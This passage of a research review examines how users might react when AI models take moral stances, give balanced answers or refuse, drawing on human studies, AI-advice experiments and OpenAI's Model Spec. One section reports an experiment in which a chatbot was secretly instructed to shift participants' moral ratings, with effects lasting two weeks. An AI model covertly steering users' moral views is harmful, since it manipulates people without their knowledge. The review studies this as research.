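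The two teams explain the penalty differently. Ruttan and colleagues found that it remained after they adjusted for listeners' guesses about the speaker's true position, so suspicion of hidden disagreement cannot fully explain it. In a study about a dinner guest, the penalty was most clearly linked to the impression that the guest did not care about the issue. Its link to suspicion that the guest was being strategic depended on how the researchers analyzed the data.

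They also found that opting out of a discussion carried almost no penalty. When a colleague opted out of a discussion about immigration, participants rated the colleague's morality at 5.48, compared with 5.74 for a colleague who agreed with them and 4.44 for one who claimed to be neutral. The Rotman School of Management, in its account of the research, describes opting out as leaving the contentious conversation completely. This result is hard to reconcile with Silver and Shaw's finding that an acquaintance who also said nothing about their own views lost trust. The setting may explain the difference, because Silver and Shaw's participants knew that the acquaintance was facing a group with a shared opinion and so had an obvious reason to hide a different one.

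How good a reason for neutrality seems also depends on the question. Ruttan and colleagues had 500 people read about a coworker who stayed neutral about a sexual harassment complaint. Lacking information was again the best excuse, with a morality rating of 4.12, compared with 3.52 for being unable to decide who was right and 3.17 for not wanting to pick sides. But here the coworker who lacked information also seemed more competent than those who didn't care or wanted to avoid conflict. It is sensible to admit not knowing what happened between two people, whereas ignorance of gun policy can look like a failure to pay attention.

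Ruttan and colleagues suspect that people judge neutrality most harshly on moral questions because they see their own moral positions as self-evident, objective truths, so they find honest indecision hard to believe. The researchers compared affirmative action with online courses in a study of 605 people. Listeners rated a speaker who was neutral on affirmative action more than a standard deviation less moral than one who agreed with them. For online courses, the difference was not significant. Listeners were also less inclined to believe that neutrality about affirmative action came from weighing the pros and cons.

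The comparison fits the researchers' explanation but does not test it, because they measured how much listeners saw an issue as a matter of right and wrong, not whether listeners thought it had a correct answer. Even the results for moral conviction were inconsistent. Participants who tied affirmative action more closely to their core moral beliefs saw a wider gap between the neutral politician and one who agreed with them, but this pattern did not appear in the dinner-guest study.

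## What the human findings predict about AI models

No published study appears to have measured what users think about moral truth and then recorded how they react when an AI model takes a moral stance, gives a balanced answer or refuses. Predictions about those reactions have to be based on the studies of people and on assumptions about how far a chatbot resembles a person.

Researchers have found that people who say a moral question has a correct answer are, on average, less tolerant of those who disagree with them about it, although strength of conviction explains part of that link. They have also measured how listeners judge speakers who say that only one answer can be correct and speakers who avoid taking a side.

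The rest of the prediction depends on three assumptions. The first is that users treat a chatbot's verdict as disagreement rather than as faulty output from a tool. The second is that they hear a bare verdict such as "abortion is wrong" as a claim that only one answer is correct, even though the speakers in the experiments by Moss et al. stated their view of moral truth outright. The third is that discomfort with a prospective roommate carries over to software, which users can close.

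The table gives the expected reaction for each kind of user and each kind of answer.

| User sees the question as | Model's answer | Expected reaction | Measured in people | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Agrees | Approval | Listeners slightly preferred the character of an ally who said that only one answer is correct (Moss et al.) | Users judge a model as they would an ally |
| Objective | Disagrees | "The model is wrong" | Objectivists were less comfortable with dissenters and thought worse of them | The discomfort extends to machines |
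| Objective | Balanced answer | "The model is evasive", mostly about grave wrongs | Listeners often distrusted speakers who avoided taking a side | Users think the model has a view, or ought to have one |
| Objective | Refuses | "The model is evasive", perhaps more mildly | Declining to take a side cost trust in some experiments, while opting out cost little in another | Objectivists mind more than relativists do |
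| Relative | Agrees | Mild objection that the model presents one view as everyone's | Relativists slightly preferred an ally who was also a relativist (Moss et al.) | Users hear a verdict as a claim about everyone |
| Relative | Disagrees | The same objection, more strongly, but less anger at an error | Relativists were more tolerant of dissenters, and listeners disliked opponents who said that only one answer is correct | Both findings apply to machines |
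| Relative | Balanced answer | Approval | Listeners thought a speaker who said that both sides can be correct was tolerant | Users take balance to mean that both sides can be right |
| Relative | Refuses | Indifference, or annoyance at getting no help | Nothing specific to relativists | The whole prediction |

The predictions about a model that disagrees have the most evidence, and those about refusals have the least. When a model gives a moral reason for refusing, the predictions about agreement and disagreement also apply.

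### Being wrong and speaking for everyone

If a model tells a user that abortion in early pregnancy is wrong, an objectivist who thinks it is permissible will object that the model has made a mistake. If the model lays out both sides instead, the same user may complain that it is dodging a question that has an answer. This complaint should be most common when the user thinks the answer is obvious, as with racial discrimination in hiring. An objectivist who is unsure about abortion might welcome a balanced answer.

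Some users decide that a model is mistaken when it disagrees with them on a moral question. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants compared their moral decisions with those of a group or an AI model and later discussed where they had differed. Those who had differed from the AI tended to think it was wrong because it had not been trained enough. One said that AI was not yet developed enough for people to trust it on such questions.

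These comments are milder than the Princeton student's remark that a defender of bank robbery "obviously has no values". If people attribute a machine's moral error to poor engineering, they may ignore the machine without condemning it. The findings about dissenting roommates would then overstate their reaction to the machine. The comments don't show that the speakers were objectivists, since a cultural relativist can also call a verdict mistaken.

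A relativist mainly objects to the model presenting one view as everyone's, and may do so even when they agree with its verdict. A woman who believes that abortion would be wrong for her may still resent a model that tells her sister the same thing. A cultural relativist might accept a verdict that matches their own society's standards but object when the model gives it to users in every country. If Lu is right that current models extend the ethics of their designers, that user could reasonably ask which society the designers had in mind.

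A company can address the complaint that its model is wrong only by defending or changing the verdict, but it could address the complaint that the model speaks for everyone by changing the wording. For example, the model could add that people with other moral standards can also be correct. The results of Moss et al. suggest that this would help most when the user disagrees with the verdict, because even objectivists thought better of an opponent who talked this way. Objectivists who agree with the verdict would probably respect the model somewhat less, especially on grave wrongs. And a company that does not believe relativism is true would be having its model endorse it in order to be liked.

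### A thousand users asking about abortion

In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 22 percent of participants said that there can be a correct answer to whether abortion in the first three months of pregnancy is permissible. Suppose that 1,000 people ask a model this question and it answers yes or no, and that, in the same proportion, 220 of them are objectivists about the question and 780 are relativists.

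The 22 percent is the only measured number in the example. It comes from 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton undergraduates in the 2000s, and with so few people the true figure even for similar students could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 33 percent. Counting everyone else as a relativist is already a simplification, since some of them may have thought that moral claims are neither true nor false. The example also assumes that:

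- half of the objectivists and half of the relativists think abortion is permissible;
- objectivists object to a stance only when it contradicts their own view;
- relativists object to any stance, because it presents one view as everyone's;
- every objectivist objects to a balanced answer, and no relativist does.

| Users who object | If 22% are objectivists | If 60% are objectivists |
|---|---|---|
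| To a stance, because it is wrong | 110 | 300 |
| To a stance, because it presents one view as everyone's | 780 | 400 |
| To a stance, for either reason | 890 | 700 |
| To a balanced answer, because it is evasive | 220 | 600 |

A 60 percent share of objectivists is realistic for some groups, at least on morality in general. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 61 percent of highly religious Americans endorsed moral objectivism. At that share, the balanced answer draws nearly three times as many objections as at 22 percent, but still fewer than taking a stance does. On these assumptions, taking a stance draws fewer objections than the balanced answer only when more than two thirds of users are objectivists.

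The assumption about relativists matters most. If they object only when the model contradicts them, 390 of the 780 object, and the total for a stance falls from 890 to 500. If 60 percent of users are objectivists, 300 objectivists and 200 relativists object, so the total is still 500. Under this assumption, a balanced answer would draw more objections than a stance whenever objectivists were a majority. No one has measured how often relativists resent a verdict they share, so the human findings don't show which answer would draw fewer objections when 60 percent of users are objectivists.

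Objectivists are probably not split evenly between opponents and supporters of abortion, because religious Princeton students were more objectivist about abortion than other students there. If such people tend to oppose abortion, objectivists will be more common among its opponents. Suppose that 34 percent of 500 opponents and 10 percent of 500 supporters are objectivists, which keeps the overall share at 22 percent. A model that called abortion permissible would then get 170 complaints from objectivists that it was wrong, while a model that called it impermissible would get 50.

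The example probably overestimates how many people would complain about the balanced answer, because a person can think that a question has a correct answer without thinking that the answer is obvious or that a chatbot should give it. More generally, the human studies found differences in degree, but the example treats them as a rule about who complains.

The prediction changes for an act that nearly everyone condemns. In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 83 percent said there can be a correct answer about whether robbing a bank to pay for a holiday is bad. If all 1,000 users agreed that it was bad, a model that condemned the robbery would contradict none of them, so at most the 170 relativists would object, while up to 830 objectivists would object to a balanced answer. The human findings therefore predict that a single policy for all moral questions, whether always taking a stance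 or always giving both sides, will annoy many users on some questions.

### Rival predictions

The intolerance prediction is that a model that gives an opposing verdict will lose more support among objectivists than among relativists who feel just as strongly about the issue. Research on trust in algorithms suggests that objectivists might instead be more accepting than relativists.

In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2019), Castelo, Lehmann and Bos found that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. They ran six experiments with more than 56,000 participants, which they summarize in *Let the Machine Decide* (2019). In one, they placed advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1 percent of viewers clicked on the human adviser and 0.5 percent on the algorithm.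 For financial advice, the figures were 1.8 and 1.6 percent.

People's sense of how objective a task is can change. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research, describes an advertisement that said studies had shown "objective, quantifiable data" to be the best way to choose a partner. It drew more clicks to the dating algorithm than a neutral advertisement did. By analogy, someone who thinks the moral question of abortion has a correct answer might be more willing to ask a machine for it.

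The analogy uses "objective" in two senses. Castelo and his coauthors call a task objective if it involves quantifiable, measurable facts. A person who thinks abortion is wrong because God forbids it is an objectivist about morality but is unlikely to think anyone can measure the answer. The dating advertisement changed people's minds about whether data or intuition works better, which is a different question from whether a correct answer exists.

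The effect may also be weaker for chatbots. In another of the experiments, participants predicting a stock index relied on an algorithm about half as much after reading that feelings drive stock prices as after reading that numerical indicators do. The difference disappeared among participants who had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions. Users of current chatbots may well believe this already.

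Later experiments give conflicting results on how much people distrust machines on subjective questions. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) had participants evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions and found no general preference for human answers. The economist Martin Abel found that workers thought AI was worse than people at recognizing the quality of their work, even when the algorithm explicitly applied human criteria. He suggests that they doubted machines' ability to judge subjectively.

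Objectivists could be both more willing to consult a model and angrier when it contradicts them, so an experiment would have to measure their trust before and after the model's verdict. If objectivists still trusted the model more than relativists did after it contradicted them, the result would favor the extension of Castelo's findings to morality. If their trust started higher than relativists' trust but fell below it, the result would favor the intolerance prediction.

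A simpler explanation may be that users care only whether the model agrees with them. Liu and Moore (2022), in *A Bayesian Multilevel Analysis of Belief Alignment Effect Predicting Human Moral Intuitions*, tested the effect of agreement in two experiments with 202 and 302 people. Participants read about an AI system that had flagged someone for possible bias, such as a loan manager who turned down unusually many same-sex couples. Participants were more willing to support an investigation when the finding matched their political and moral beliefs, but they did not trust the AI more or think it fairer.

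These results only partly support the idea that agreement is all that matters. Agreement affected people's willingness to go along with the AI, but not their judgments of fairness and trust, which are closer to perceived legitimacy. Even the effect on willingness may have little to do with AI, since someone who opposes discrimination against same-sex couples has a reason to want it investigated whoever reports it. The AI had also reported a statistical anomaly rather than a moral conclusion.

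If only agreement matters, an opposing verdict should lower a model's ratings equally among objectivists and relativists with equally strong opinions. A larger drop among objectivists would favor the intolerance prediction. The number of complaints alone would not distinguish these two explanations. In the worked example, if relativists object only to verdicts they disagree with, 500 users object to a stance whatever the share of objectivists. The number would be the same if users' views of moral truth had no effect.

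Some people may deny that a machine has the standing to make moral judgments at all. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), participants were more favorable to AI that checks whether people comply with moral standards than to AI that makes moral decisions. Their average preference for AI was 46.89 for checking compliance and 34.47 for making decisions, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. When explaining their judgments, participants tended to say that moral decisions need a "human touch". For compliance, they more often mentioned that AI has no ulterior motives.

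The accountability of whoever uses the machine may also matter. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI. They could predict very accurately which ones people would find acceptable from how many participants called each one risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability. The study predicted average acceptance without measuring beliefs about moral truth, but those beliefs could still matter for predicting which users will object to a particular answer.

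If users object because they think a model lacks the standing to make moral judgments, they should object even to verdicts they share, and objectivists should object as often as relativists. Relativists who think the model is speaking for everyone would also object to verdicts they share, so researchers would need a human comparison. They could show all participants the same moral answer, telling half that a person wrote it and the rest that a model did. If participants objected only when they thought a model wrote the answer, that would suggest they were objecting to its standing. If contradicted objectivists reacted more harshly than contradicted relativists to both the person and the model, that would support the intolerance prediction.

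### The nearest thing to a direct test

Zheng and her coauthors came closest to testing the link between views about moral truth and reactions to AI. They suggest that an objectivist may care less about who delivers moral guidance, since a machine, a priest or a scripture could convey the same truth. Someone who thinks the value of advice depends on the adviser's identity and social position would have more reason to reject advice from a machine.

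In two preregistered studies in 2025, researchers asked 695 American adults how often they sought moral advice from an AI chatbot, from 1 (never) to 7 (once a day or more), and how objective they thought morality was. People who prayed and attended services more often saw morality as more objective and consulted chatbots more. But when the researchers held religious behavior constant, belief in moral objectivity did not significantly predict how often people consulted a chatbot in either study. In the second study, someone at the top of the seven-point objectivity scale was estimated to score only about a quarter of a point higher on the frequency scale than someone at the bottom.

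This result gives little support to the idea that objectivists are more open to AI advice, but it does not test the intolerance prediction. Participants reported how often they consulted chatbots, not how they reacted to the answers, and a person who often asks a chatbot for moral advice can still get angry when it contradicts them. A single question about morality in general also cannot capture the fact that most people treat some moral issues as objective and others as not. Many participants may also have misunderstood "objective", as most of Bush and Moss's respondents did.

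Zheng and colleagues also asked whether chatbots are trusted authorities on moral advice, which is closer to perceived legitimacy. Their main analyses relate the answers to religious behavior and advice-seeking, but not to belief in moral objectivity. They have published their data, so other researchers could calculate this last correlation without a new study.

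## Experiments on AI moral advice and AI moral verdicts

In experiments where an AI model took a moral stance, participants generally trusted it less than a person who gave the same moral advice, but they often moved towards the advice anyway. The experimenters measured trust, agreement or changes of mind, but apparently not participants' views about moral truth, so the results can only partly test the rival predictions about objectivists and relativists.

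### Trust in human and AI advisers

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that people consult about what is morally right. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four preregistered studies, with 2,604 participants, that compared trust in such systems with trust in human advisers. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save several others. The advisers were human for some participants and AI for the rest, and everyone saw one adviser recommend the sacrifice and another reject it.

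Advice to make the sacrifice is utilitarian, because it is based only on consequences. Advice to reject it because killing is wrong is deontological, because it is based on duties or rights. Participants trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than deontological ones, whether human or AI.

The penalty for utilitarian advice therefore applies to people as well as AI. Myers and Everett cite earlier research, including a study in 22 countries, in which people trusted someone less for endorsing such a sacrifice, even after the researchers controlled for participants' own views of what was right. One explanation is that someone willing to harm an individual for the greater good seems unpredictable, or not very committed to the people around them. But the penalty may affect AI more often than people, because participants expected AI to give utilitarian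 answers.

Even participants who agreed with an AI adviser's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human adviser. They may have thought a machine had no standing to judge moral questions, so agreeing with it once changed little. Or they may have thought the AI had reached the right answer through reasoning that would soon lead it to a wrong one. Enough good answers might change the minds of people who distrust the AI's reasoning, but those who think a machine lacks standing would presumably object however well it performed.

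The studies varied whether the adviser was a person or a machine, but they did not identify which participants were objectivists, so they cannot show whether the AI lost more trust among people who thought the dilemma had a correct answer.

The preference for human advisers also appears outside Britain. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (Claessens, Bocian and colleagues, 2026) found it among 6,896 people in 12 countries, especially when the advice was utilitarian. This result is an average, so people in some of those countries may still trust human and AI advisers about equally.

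In those studies, participants knew whether the adviser was a person or a machine. In *A moral Turing test*, from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and guessed whether a person or a language model had written each one. They did better than chance but were right less than 75 percent of the time. Overall they did not prefer the human justifications, and in particularly hard moral cases they favored the machine's. Yet they were less likely to agree with a justification when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

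The researchers call this an anti-AI bias, and it may be one, but participants guessed the source rather than having it assigned by an experimenter, so their opinion of a justification could have influenced their guess. Participants tended to disagree with justifications that weighed costs and benefits, possibly because they expected AI to reason that way. Someone who disliked a cost-benefit argument could have concluded from the argument itself that a machine had written it.

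### Verdicts that fit the user's politics

Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, report three preregistered experiments with 804 people. The first two appear to be the ones they published in 2022, since the participant numbers match after allowing for one exclusion in each. In 2022 they found that people were more willing to act on an AI's finding when it suited their politics, but did not trust the AI more or think it fairer. With a third experiment and new analyses, they now conclude that political fit also affects trust and perceived fairness.

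One scenario involves a loan manager who turned down unusually many same-sex couples, which a liberal is likely to want investigated. In another, the AI flags a judge for ruling too often against companies accused of pollution, a flag more likely to please a conservative. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 on a slider how much they agreed with statements such as "I trust the AI's judgement in this case" and "I believe that the AI is being fair in this case".

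Liu and Moore also measured general attitudes to AI with a 20-item questionnaire. These attitudes predicted the ratings, and political fit predicted the ratings even after controlling for them. So a liberal and a conservative who are equally enthusiastic about AI may disagree about whether a system is trustworthy, depending on whom it has accused.

The conclusion may have changed because the third experiment measured participants' views on the issues in the scenarios, while the first two measured only how liberal or conservative they were on economic, social and foreign policy. Many people who are conservative about taxes don't object to same-sex couples getting mortgages, so a general political scale is a poor guide to whether someone agrees with a given verdict.

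These results strengthen the view that users judge a model largely by whether it agrees with them, because agreement now seems to affect what people think of the AI as well as what they are willing to do with its output. General attitudes to AI also mattered, so agreement can't be the only factor. However, the results do not favor the agreement view over the intolerance prediction, because Liu and Moore did not measure whether an unwelcome verdict reduced objectivists' trust in the AI more than other people's.

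The results are harder to reconcile with the idea, extended from Castelo's work, that people will accept a machine's moral verdict if they see the question as objective. Spotting an unusual pattern in loan decisions is about as quantifiable as a task with moral consequences can be, yet participants' politics still affected whether they trusted the AI to do it. Some participants, though, may have doubted that the pattern was evidence of prejudice.

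### Religious users

In the two surveys of 695 Americans by Zheng and colleagues, people who prayed and attended services more often also sought moral advice from a chatbot more often, with correlations of .31 in the first survey and .33 in the second. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. This is some evidence against the idea that objectivists generally reject moral advice from machines, because religious people who ground morality in God tend to be more objectivist.

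The researchers then looked for factors that might explain the link. The table shows how much of the link each factor could account for when analyzed alone.

| Possible explanation | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| Often seeks moral advice from other, non-religious sources | 81% | 66% |
| Sees chatbots as trusted authorities on moral advice | 38% | 32% |
| Defers to authority (the stronger of two measures) | not asked | 32% |
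| Sees chatbots as humanlike | not asked | 26% |
| Is open-minded about moral issues | 14% | 12% |
| Believes that morality is objective | 1% (not significant) | 4% (not significant) |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the factors overlap. When the researchers put the stronger factors into one model, only the habit of seeking moral advice widely and the belief that chatbots are trusted authorities still made a separate difference. In that model, the direct link between religion and chatbot use disappeared in the first survey, but a small link remained in the second.

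Religious people seek moral advice from chatbots more often mostly because they seek it more often from nearly everyone. They do not seem to be replacing other advisers with chatbots. In the second survey, the link between religiosity and chatbot use was stronger among people with easier access to other sources of advice, but this result did not hold up with other measures of religiosity and interest.

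The evidence that belief in chatbots as trusted authorities plays a role is weaker than it appears in the table. In the second survey, religious people were no more likely to hold this belief once the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics. Their combined model uses the unadjusted figure. Religious Americans may see chatbots as moral authorities partly because they differ from non-religious Americans in some other way.

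The surveys have other limits. Participants rated every source of advice on the same scale, so those inclined to pick high numbers would seem to use chatbots, and every other source, more than they do. Zheng and her coauthors point out that religious participants may be reluctant to admit consulting a machine about right and wrong, which would make their chatbot use look lower than it is.

In the surveys, religious participants were more objectivist but still consulted chatbots more, which is evidence against a simple rule that objectivists reject AI. The surveys don't show whether objectivists turn against a model after it contradicts them.

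Religious institutions have been more wary of AI than many of their members. IBTimes UK's *Should You Confess Sins to AI?* (2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,800 Latter-day Saints in the United States that found growing openness to discussing ethical dilemmas, and even personal worthiness, with AI. Church leaders have warned members not to treat AI as religious guidance. Zheng and her coauthors mention an AI "priest" on a Catholic website that lost its clerical title within two days of launching, after a public backlash. Some believers are apparently willing to discuss morality with AI but object to presenting it as clergy.

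### Influence without trust

Claessens and colleagues found that participants in the twelve-country study tended to adjust their moral judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when the advice was deontological, even though they trusted AI advisers less.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, examined this gap in three experiments with everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to their uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. In the first experiment, 189 people in the United Kingdom read four sentences of advice favoring either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but it was attributed to either ChatGPT or Frederick Shields, supposedly a philosopher with a doctorate.

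Participants marked what should be done on a 100-point scale. Those who had read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who had read altruistic advice, and it made no significant difference whether the advice was attributed to a philosopher or to ChatGPT. But participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than ChatGPT (57.6 versus 51.1 out of 100). They also rated him as more trustworthy than ChatGPT when the advice was altruistic.

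The second experiment made some participants think very badly of the AI before it gave moral advice. The 490 participants tried a chatbot called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When one participant asked the useless version how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. Participants then saw prewritten advice on a dilemma they had already answered, and this advice did not depend on which version they had used.

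Participants trusted the useless version much less, but its advice was not significantly less influential. The reported coefficients imply that people who received selfish advice moved about 17.6 points towards the selfish option on the 100-point scale, whichever version they used. The experiment could have missed a difference of several points, but not a drop in influence as large as the drop in trust.

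Most people started out on the altruistic side, so the selfish advice contradicted them. On average they still moved towards it, even though they rated AdviceAI as less trustworthy after selfish advice than after altruistic advice. If contradiction works the same way elsewhere, a model could lose a user's trust and still change the user's mind. But the price of a laptop isn't central to anyone's moral identity, and people with strong convictions about abortion may be much harder to move.

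In the third experiment, Landes and colleagues tested whether people were persuaded by the reasons given with the advice. They gave 663 people selfish advice with good reasons, with no reasons, or with absurd ones, such as that laptops become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. Advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points in the selfish direction. The reported averages imply a shift of about 10 points for advice with good reasons, which was not significantly larger, though the reasons may have helped a little. Advice with absurd reasons backfired, moving answers about 7 points in the altruistic direction.

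Landes and his coauthors conclude that people defer to an AI's recommendation as long as it seems good enough. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, similarly found that adding a justification did not make advice more persuasive in a dilemma about sacrificing someone. In the laptop case, however, the version without reasons recommended selling "for more money" and then repeated the facts, including the $300 offer, so participants could have found a reason to be selfish in the text without deferring to the AI.

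In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff also found no meaningful difference between the persuasive effects of human and AI moral advice in any of four studies. In the last study, participants made a moral decision, received advice and then decided again. They stuck to their first decision much less often when the advice opposed it, and they were more likely to revise it if they found the advice helpful. But they may have found the advice helpful because they had revised their decision, since someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to call the advice helpful.

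A conversation may have longer-lasting effects than a few sentences of advice. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people in Hong Kong rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation away from morality.

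The first chatbot argued for leniency when a participant's rating was above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness when it was below. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 right after the conversation and was 6.81 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, which happened with only 26 of the participants who returned, the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and was 4.67 two weeks later. Ratings of acts participants had discussed with the other chatbot hardly changed.

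The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people answer a second time, even without a chatbot. The comparison ratings started close to the middle, so they had little room to drift. Teng and her coauthors report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation, but the size of the effect remains uncertain because there were so few participants.

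Participants found the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer that people did not notice the attempt to influence them. That may be right, although people can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. Either way, asking participants how convincing they found the chatbot would not have shown which one had changed their moral judgments.

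### Blind comparisons of AI and human moral reasoning

The first studies of chatbots as moral advisers mostly hid the source of the advice from participants. In *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, Dolan (2024) described a comparison in which people tended to find AI answers to moral dilemmas more virtuous and trustworthy than human ones, and noted concern that people might accept AI advice uncritically. In other early comparisons, people preferred the answers of OpenAI's models to those of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist.

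Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, studied both how good AI advice seems when its source is hidden and how people react when they know it comes from an AI. In a blind pilot study, members of the public, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy compared Appiah's published advice with GPT-4's. Participants chose GPT-4's as the more useful in 57 percent of comparisons. The academics and clergy did so in 55.5 percent, but only 11 of them made these comparisons, so their preference could easily be due to chance.

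For the main experiment, the researchers divided 642 people into three groups.

| What participants saw | What they chose between | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | Receiving advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT | 72.6% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with the sources named | Which advice was more useful to the reader who had asked | 53.2% |
| The dilemma and both answers, with the sources hidden | Which advice was more useful to the reader who had asked | 46.3% |

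Meincke and colleagues interpret the fall from 72.6 to 53.2 percent as a sign that people's aversion to AI advice shrinks once they see how good it is. That may explain part of the fall, but the two groups also answered different questions. The first group said whom they would want to hear from, and the second said which text was more useful. A person could think moral advice should come from a human and still judge the machine's answer to be better. Only the last two groups answered the same question, and naming the sources changed the result by about seven percentage points.

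### Trust, agreement and entitlement

The 72.6 percent figure may be the best evidence here about perceived legitimacy, because the participants had no particular answer to agree or disagree with. But it doesn't measure legitimacy itself, since people can prefer a human adviser without thinking that an AI model oversteps by giving moral advice, just as they can prefer one doctor without denying that another is qualified.

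*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, gave participants advice on an ethical decision from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority. One wrote that it "is a computer program and does not know moral correctness". Another accepted that the robot probably had decent information behind its suggestion, but did not fully trust its moral reasoning. When participants followed the robot's advice, they gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better.

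As the standing explanation predicts, some people agree with a machine's verdict but still deny its moral authority. Most of these remarks, however, are about competence. People say that a computer does not understand morality, which is a reason to distrust its advice, but they don't say whether it may offer advice at all. The remarks also seem inconsistent with the evidence that people defer to AI recommendations, though people may well be bad at reporting what influenced them. In the third experiment by Landes and his coauthors, participants mostly denied that the AI's recommendation had affected their answers, although on average it had.

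Survey questions often ask about trust and authority together. Zheng and her coauthors asked whether chatbots are "trusted authorities" on moral advice, but someone who thinks chatbots are accurate but have no authority has no good way to answer. Liu and Moore asked whether the AI was being fair "in this case" after participants had seen whom it accused. A low rating may therefore reflect only dislike of the verdict, as with the Supreme Court's ruling on assisted suicide.

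The people who wrote to the Ethicist had asked for a moral opinion, and most of the other experiments also present the AI as an adviser whose job is to recommend something. The situation is different when a model volunteers a moral judgment while helping someone draft a letter. The advice experiments also vary whether the advice comes from a person or a machine, but not which company built the machine, so they can't show whether people object to the company.

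Few of the dilemmas were about the issues on which people most often say that both sides can be right, such as abortion and assisted dying. Participants chose between a promise and $100, or between one life and several. A relativist who objects when a model presents one view as everyone's would have had little reason to object to advice about an uncle's laptop.

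## Experiments and usage records on balanced answers and refusals

When a chatbot answers a moral question, it partly follows rules that a company wrote. OpenAI (2025) publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document about how its models should behave. Under the October 2025 version, if a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But if asked whether genocide is justified or whether slavery should be legal, it should clearly say that these are wrong.

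OpenAI divides moral questions much as participants in studies of folk metaethics do, with grave wrongs on one side and public controversies on the other. An individual user may divide them differently, though. Someone who thinks abortion is murder does not regard it as an open question, whatever others think. OpenAI concedes that its rule may be controversial, because a model may stay neutral about things that some people consider morally wrong. It defends the rule by arguing that an assistant should help humanity rather than shape it.

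In the same version, OpenAI warns against too much neutrality. The model should plainly answer questions that involve no moral ambiguity. One example is whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, which OpenAI wants the model to answer with "Yes" rather than a paragraph about how complex the question is. OpenAI also calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "a form of agenda" that implicitly endorses the status quo.

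Other companies can change these defaults. A business that builds a product on OpenAI's model may instruct it to oppose affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that users may not know this. A user who objects to the answer could then easily blame the wrong company.

OpenAI has said little about moral truth. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) comes closest, in a passage on why very intelligent models would still need written rules. In mathematics, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because success has objective criteria, but models often deal with matters on which there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". Both objectivists and relativists can accept that claim, because it could mean only that people disagree. The contrast with mathematics suggests a less objectivist view, but OpenAI may mean only that nobody can check a moral answer the way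 they can check a proof.

In the same post, OpenAI worries that if its models followed only instructions that fit its own idea of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a concern about legitimacy. A company could be certain that there is a correct answer about euthanasia and still doubt that it should give that answer to everyone.

OpenAI has since reorganized the Spec's guidance around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, reports that the new version adds principles on social norms and on helping users to understand and decide for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new Spec "philosophically and practically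 similar" to the old one, so OpenAI's general approach to contested questions has probably survived, even if the wording has changed. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes.

### Approval of balanced answers on divisive issues

The largest test of balanced answers is by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They note that in July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors, although nobody had settled how to define or measure neutrality in an AI model. They base their definition on the purpose of neutrality, which they take to be keeping the trust of people on both sides of a dispute.

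Suppose two groups disagree about an issue, and each gives every possible answer an approval score, *s*₁ from the first group and *s*₂ from the second. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one group more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap between the scores, |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Equal approval alone is not enough, because an answer that both groups hated equally would also have a gap of zero.

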